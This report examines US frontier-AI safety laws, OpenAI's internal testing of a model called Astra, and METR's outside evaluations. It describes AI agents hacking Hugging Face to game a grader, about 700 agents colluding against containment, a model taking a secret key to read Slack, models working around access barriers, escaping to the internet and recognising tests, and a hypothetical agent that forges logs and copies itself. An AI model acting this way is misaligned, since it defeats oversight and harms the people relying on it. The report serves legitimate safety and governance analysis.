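On the public facts, the breach was probably not a critical safety incident, mainly because the deception must be aimed at the developer. If the agent tricked anything, it was the Australian server. The published timeline doesn't describe the agent hiding its actions from OpenAI, and the delay in discovery may reflect the number of runs to review. It is also hard to say that a model subverted safeguards its developer had left off. OpenAI holds the evidence that could change this conclusion, such as any logs showing that the agent had disguised its requests to get past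 a network filter.

If it had been one, a report would have been due in Illinois by about 15 August and in California by 27 August, counting from 12 August. OpenAI emailed Australia 29 days after 12 August. But the reports would have gone to state officials, and none of the three acts requires a developer to tell the victim. The acts also set no deadline for a developer to search its logs, so the nearly eight weeks between the breach and 12 August would not have counted.

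Suppose a frontier agent doing routine coding work copies itself to an outside server and forges log entries so that its developer's monitoring software raises no alarm. The developer discovers the copy but cannot shut it down, and the copy disables the drug pumps in a hospital, killing a patient. This would plainly qualify, because one death caused by a loss of control is enough. The forged logs would probably meet the deception criterion even if the patient had survived.

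### Models that never leave the company

The Medicare agent was internal, and much AI work now happens on models that outsiders cannot use. The state laws cover such models. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively in-house.

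Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can propose another reasonable schedule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the state's new AI office to agree to the change. In California, the developer only has to notify the state in writing, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

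The public sees very little of this, because state officials must keep the summaries confidential and public records laws do not cover them or the incident reports. Nobody can therefore use a records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to California. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning that it makes the model available to someone else, so a company could use a model for its own research for a year without publishing that report. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can let them test a model early without having to publish the report.

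Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a provider puts a model on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble also leaves out purely internal use that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer that sells access to one model and keeps a stronger one for itself may therefore have few EU duties for the stronger one, even though that model may pose the greater risk.

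### What falls outside the thresholds

Serious harm can fall short of the American thresholds. An incident that kills exactly 50 people does not count as catastrophic, because the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model commits 10,000 separate frauds averaging $200,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, but the developer can argue that no single incident came close to the $1 billion threshold. In New York and Illinois, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

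A harm of any size falls outside the definition if the model's conduct isn't on the list. The list covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a frontier model to plan and carry out a $2 billion cyberattack and approved each step, the attack would not qualify unless the model also evaded someone's control. Accidents can also fall outside the definition. If a model used across a hospital chain made the same dosing error everywhere and 60 patients died, its conduct would not resemble murder or assault, which generally require intent or a similar state of mind. The EU's definition of a serious incident would cover those deaths if they happened in Europe and the model led to them.

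Some incidents that OpenAI has disclosed may fall into these gaps. In July 2026 the company said that its models had hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this happened "during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Unless it caused an injury or enormous damage, the hack would be reportable only under the deception provision, and whether it qualified might depend on what the evaluation was designed to test. OpenAI later labelled two other incidents "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), but a company's label does not decide whether an incident meets the statutory definition.

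A developer that stays below 10^26 operations has no duties under the state acts, however capable its model is. The threshold measures computing power because a company can estimate that before training starts, while dangerous capabilities may become apparent only in tests. But computing power is an imperfect guide to capability, because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers and get much of the stronger model's ability with far less computation. New York also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, an exemption that SB 53 lacks, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

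The statutes also mostly don't cover companies that build on someone else's model. A vendor that rents access to a frontier model for its hospital triage tool hasn't trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer. The law is less clear about a company that downloads a frontier model's weights and fine-tunes them. California and New York define a frontier developer partly by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used very little. But a regulator could argue that the original training run counts towards the adapted model's total, which would make it a frontier model too.

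Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations, and few companies that adapt models use nearly that much. Yet a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

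Legislators left some dangers off the state list or did not foresee them. A model that manipulated millions of voters, for example, would not fit any of the listed kinds of conduct unless it also evaded control. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the state may keep adjusting which companies the law covers without reconsidering which dangers it covers.

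Conduct that these acts do not cover can still be illegal. The New York and Illinois acts state that their duties add to those under other laws, so rules on computer crime, product safety and negligence continue to apply.

### Why legislators kept the scope narrow

California's legislature wrote in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. Three advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*.

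Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as starting with structured transparency, which builds evidence for later rules without freezing a technology that many people consider valuable. The veto of SB 1047 also suggests a political reason, since a broader law might not have been enacted.

Senator Edly-Allen, a sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, spoke of AI's promise for curing disease and the responsibility to confront its catastrophic risks, in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Her House counterpart, Daniel Didech, said the bill addressed "the most catastrophic risks" to public safety. The bill passed the House unanimously, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A narrow law is easier to agree on, and a small state office can realistically supervise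 a few very large companies.

Critics reply that even the companies the laws cover face too little scrutiny. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify whether a developer follows its own framework. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". From 2028, Illinois's audit requirement will partly address the objection about verification. Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) questions whether New York's act goes far enough and notes that it lets developers argue that someone else was responsible for an incident.

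The case for sparing small companies is reasonable, but it does not justify defining an incident so narrowly. Reporting a break-in like the Medicare one would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little. If the laws are meant to build evidence for later rules, near misses are some of the most useful evidence, because regulators can learn from them before anyone dies. Aviation authorities collect near-miss reports for this reason.

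The states will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents they have reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Under the current definition, those summaries may contain very few cases. New York may be able to fix this most easily, because its act lets the state's AI office consider further reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

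## Testing and red-teaming inside the company

The state laws require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but mostly let them choose their own tests. The public sees part of the results in a system card, which a developer releases with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is detailed enough to show how the process works and where it is weak.

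### From a feared harm to a release decision

Testing starts with a harm the developer wants to prevent. OpenAI, for example, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

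Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon, so the developer looks for a skill that the novice would need and probably lacks. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how for working out why an experiment failed, so it gave Astra four sets of troubleshooting questions. On one set of 322 virology questions, 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of the others, and Astra scored 55.8%. On a set about flawed laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.4%, below the threshold of 54%. It passed the other three thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

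A written test may not measure the dangerous ability that testers are worried about. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether questions about pathogens test the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Astra's virology score suggests that one barrier has weakened, but it doesn't show that a novice with Astra would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI accepts that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help might change its conclusion.

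Testers next try to draw out everything the model can do, because a low score may only reflect a poor prompt, missing tools or a refusal to answer. On a set of 60 questions about biological threats, Astra scored 63.3%, equivalent to 38 correct answers and well below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers. Whether the model scored above or below the threshold therefore depended on how OpenAI counted those 16 questions. Counting them as correct is the cautious choice, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI still calls its results a lower bound, because more training, better prompts or longer runs could reveal further abilities.

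Testing a model's full abilities can itself be dangerous. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full abilities.

Red-teamers then attack the safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. It also used automated attackers that adjusted each attempt based on the model's previous answer. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's filters, so they measured only the model's own resistance.

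Test results help determine whether a model is released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and one rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

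Testing interrupted work on Astra and delayed its release, but did not prevent it. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced a pause in internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, the highest threshold. The company confirmed this on 1 September and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

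A developer can also release a model to some people and not others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. In the later Fable 5.2, less capable models answer many of the queries that the safeguards flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Specialists can apply for fuller access.

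### Reviews at three stages

A model can do damage while its developer is still training it, so the first safety review should come before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

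| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In training and tests, cut off from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | In employees' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | The model's own behaviour, automated filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | With customers | The model's own behaviour, automated filters and investigations after the event |

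Before employees can use a model outside its isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. OpenAI runs more tests before public release and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. After release, software and people look for misuse by users and for signs that the model is going beyond its instructions. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which tests before release cannot do.

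OpenAI wants to support these reviews with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. One supporting claim would be that it can't reach the internet, with the results of attempted break-outs as evidence. Another would be that staff can stop it quickly if it gets online. A reviewer can challenge each step separately. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

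OpenAI's own incidents show how such an argument can fail. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software components. On 20 September a model in training reached it through the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The monitoring software also now alerts security staff and stops the job automatically, but only if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

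OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A buyer told that a model "has a safety case" should therefore ask to see the argument, because the term doesn't yet guarantee a particular standard.

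### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The bound is therefore about 3 in 1,000. When the number of clean trials is large, dividing 3 by that number closely approximates the full formula. If people use the model ten million times a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 means 30,000 failures a day. The test can't rule out that many failures, though it doesn't predict them. To lower the bound to one in a million uses, or ten failures a day, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

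The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the developer wrote 100 prompts and reworded each one ten times, and the rewording made no difference, it effectively ran only 100 trials and the bound is about 3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied 60 medical cases in 16 ways, and the resulting 960 responses likewise carry less information than responses to 960 separate cases would.

The trials must also resemble real use, with each kind of use in the same proportion. A thousand coding tasks without a failure are almost no evidence about the failure rate in conversations with teenagers. The grader also has to recognise every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles to 6 in 1,000.

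The Astra system card provides real data for this calculation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitoring model then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%), the range that includes deleting cloud data without asking. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Level 4 is for acts that form part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions, and neither model received a flag at that level. With no level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of such acts is about 1 in 18,000. At ten million similar tasks a day, there could still be up to about 550 of them daily.

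Even that figure depends on assumptions the data only partly meet. OpenAI's employees are not typical customers, and the company warns against reading the result as a direct measure of safety in outside use. The simulation was good but not perfect. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The grading also relied on the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. The drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

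Red-teaming looks for the worst case, so these formulas don't apply to it. An attacker searches for a prompt that works instead of picking prompts at random from ordinary use, so if 1,000 attacks fail, the developer can't report a failure rate below 3 in 1,000.

A model's resistance to an attacker depends on how it holds up over many attempts. In OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 330 attempts. A real attacker may need fewer attempts, because they can learn from each refusal. They can then share the working prompt with thousands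 of people.

A clean result in a worst-case test can also make people overconfident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautioned that this result does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. In a different simulated exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden or unmentioned targets in some runs.

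### Faults that no statute names

Through their own testing, companies find many faults that the law would not catch, or would catch only after someone complained. In one simulated task, an employee asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's internal chat. Nobody was hurt, and none of the frontier laws mentions this kind of behaviour, but a hospital or bank would want to know about it before giving the model access to its systems.

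Other tests in the card measure similar habits. When a barrier such as an "access denied" message came up during a task, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without the usual safeguards. A regulator would struggle to write a rule against excessive persistence, but a developer can measure it, change the training and measure it again.

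A developer can also test whether a proposed fix works. OpenAI put its models in workplace scenarios full of ambiguous instructions and counted unauthorised transactions, such as purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 38.0% of the relevant cases. With a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 7.4%. For Astra, the policy lowered the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. The rates are high because OpenAI designed the scenarios to provoke mistakes, so they help compare versions but don't predict how many customers will lose money.

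Much of this work depended on access that outsiders lack when they can only send questions to the finished product. OpenAI's staff could read the model's reasoning and rebuild the workspaces in which colleagues had used earlier models.

### Grades for nine companies

Astra's card is unusually detailed, and a single company's best-documented release is a poor guide to the industry. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

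Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In risk assessment, the area closest to the testing described here, the top three companies each received a C+ and four of the nine received an F.

The Index is better evidence of how little most companies disclose than of which model is safest. Its grades reflect expert judgement of what companies disclosed, so a company that tests well but publishes little will score badly. Some indicators concern politics more than testing, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. The Index also predates Astra and the changes that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

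### How in-house testing goes wrong

A company that tests its own product loses money for every week that testing delays the release. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had struck "a good balance". Automation can run more tests in less time, but it doesn't give people more time to think about a surprising result. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that it will sometimes accept a delay, but both followed incidents in which its models had escaped containment.

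The people bound by a threshold can often change it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. There is a serious argument for that condition, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But it also means outsiders can't predict how a company will respond to a bad test result. The institute also recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

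Changing the tests, even for a good scientific reason, can have the same effect as changing the threshold. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical ability in biology and added three that it considers more informative. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI also reported results on the retired tests one last time, without which readers could not judge the switch.

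Selective reporting is harder to detect, because readers can't count the tests that a company left out. If a model's true failure rate is 3 in 1,000, a test of 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of showing no failures. A company that ran 20 such tests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and could publish only that one. Astra's card does contain unwelcome findings, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in how well monitors can follow the model among its seven main points. Honest reports can still contain errors. On 22 September, 19 days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. A simple defence against selective reporting is to list the tests before running them and then account for every one.

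A model may also learn a test's questions and answers in training if they appear online, and its score then measures memory. This makes the model look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge and, worse, safer than it is on a test of good behaviour. OpenAI kept its 60 questions about biological threats unpublished for this reason.

A subtler leak occurs when a developer trains a model against the same kind of attack it later uses to test it. OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's attacks to obtain the 99.79% figure. When it used a collection from an outside firm, Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. The two figures measure different things, but the second is better evidence of how the model handles attacks its developer did not design. For its fixed set of jailbreaks, OpenAI took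 half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, and the gap between the two models' level-3 flags remained when OpenAI excluded those cases. But a monitor can only exclude cases in which the model writes down its suspicion. Building tests from records of real work makes them harder to recognise, and monitoring after release can reveal behaviour that the tests did not provoke.

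## Evaluation by outside organisations and government institutes

Unlike developers, outside evaluators lose no money when testing delays a release. They may test a model before release, review the developer's argument that it is safe, or investigate after something has gone wrong. In 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did all three at leading American developers. It also published many of the terms on which the companies gave it access, and those terms limit what readers can conclude from its findings.

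### Testing a model before release

Developers give evaluators access to a model so they can test it before release. METR mainly measures how much a model can do without a person guiding each step. One of its measures is the "time horizon". METR gives the model software tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A test score can mislead if the model cheats or deliberately does badly. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of METR's questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

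Outside evaluation usually needs the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them from partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which let anyone download the weights. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments but accepts free use of their models.

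Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Another weakness is that testing a model just before release is too late to prevent harm from its earlier use by the developer's staff. METR was already making this argument in January 2025, according to *Updates*, its list of publications.

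### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) therefore assessed companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The pilot had five steps:

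1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving.
3. METR tested the models, combined the results with public evidence and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
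5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but they had no right to approve the text.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence METR used and what it found. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and companies' accounts of how they used agents | Where progress was cheap to verify, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents |
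| Motive: might agents attempt them? | Incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests; information about how companies trained the models | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no egregious bids for long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite safeguards? | Companies' descriptions of their monitoring, experiments on models' reasoning, and a METR researcher's tests from inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied |

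METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly could have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' efforts to find and stop them. "Plausibly" is METR's judgement, since no formula turns six benchmarks and a collection of incidents into a probability. METR put little weight on staged tests of whether models misbehave and more on real incidents, which is sensible because a model may recognise a staged test. However, this makes the finding on motive depend on which incidents the companies noticed and shared with METR.

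METR expected larger and sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the finding was never meant to last.

### What the companies could keep out

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether other companies joined and then left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may not represent the industry.

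The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it describes this judgement as subjective. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were removed without notice.

METR held some things back too, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, as any careful author would, and it stands by its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a hospital choosing between two developers would want such a comparison.

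Even so, METR had more independence in the pilot than under earlier arrangements, in which companies had required it to submit certain reports for their approval.

### A longer look at one company

METR's next exercise ran from August to October 2026 and focused on how much AI was speeding up AI research at one company, Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

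METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main calculation, based on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical noise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's estimate, which doesn't cover open-ended work.

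The publication terms were more explicit than in the pilot. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

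Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a credible reason to keep research data secret, but it means the public has to take METR's word for the result. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different figure.

### Reviewing a developer's own argument

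Checking the reasoning in a risk report that the developer has already written takes less work than running a full investigation. The reviewer can find gaps in the argument, but depends heavily on the evidence the developer chose to collect. METR has done such reviews for Anthropic since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence in the conclusion rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

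METR's next review was more critical. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section covered the risk that a model could take over scientific work and so speed up dangerous technology. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

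The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. This covered estimates of both 1% and 45%, so even if every employee chose it, the result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

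Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR classed this miscount as a significant issue. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

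METR also found a gap in the logic, since ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. AI that did all the engineering and ran all the experiments could speed up progress enormously, even if people still had to choose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A buyer who read only the final verdict would miss this. It matters for the next model because the same survey could produce the same reassuring answer even if the danger were real.

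Anthropic saw METR's list of disagreements in March and a draft of the review in April. METR then expected Anthropic to make two corrections to the risk report. One would make clear that an employee had never directly answered the question, and the other would add the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. METR therefore dropped those two criticisms from its updated review. The main finding stayed the same, because better wording could not fix the survey's flaws. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it allowed it and made no redactions.

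METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again held a veto, though METR expected different terms in future.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the much greater access provided in the August to October exercise. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

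*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the extra access revealed. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but only someone with the private report could see how close that estimate was to two.

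These reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### Investigating after an incident

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal on 28 July for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the proposal. On the evening of 29 July, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research group, began work at OpenAI's offices.

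OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. In their first reports, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data and pointed out gaps in it, so the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. They spent six days there in total and obtained about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

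The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had reported, from OpenAI's early account, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automated grader worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could get a passing score. If agents are attacking the grader because some of their tasks can't be solved, locking away the answers would not remove the problem. The finding also fits the pattern of overreach on hard tasks that METR had described in its pilot two months before the attack.

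OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine. Earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs were outside their remit. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR stated that its notes in the text mark every important redaction. METR also knew that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and this affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing.

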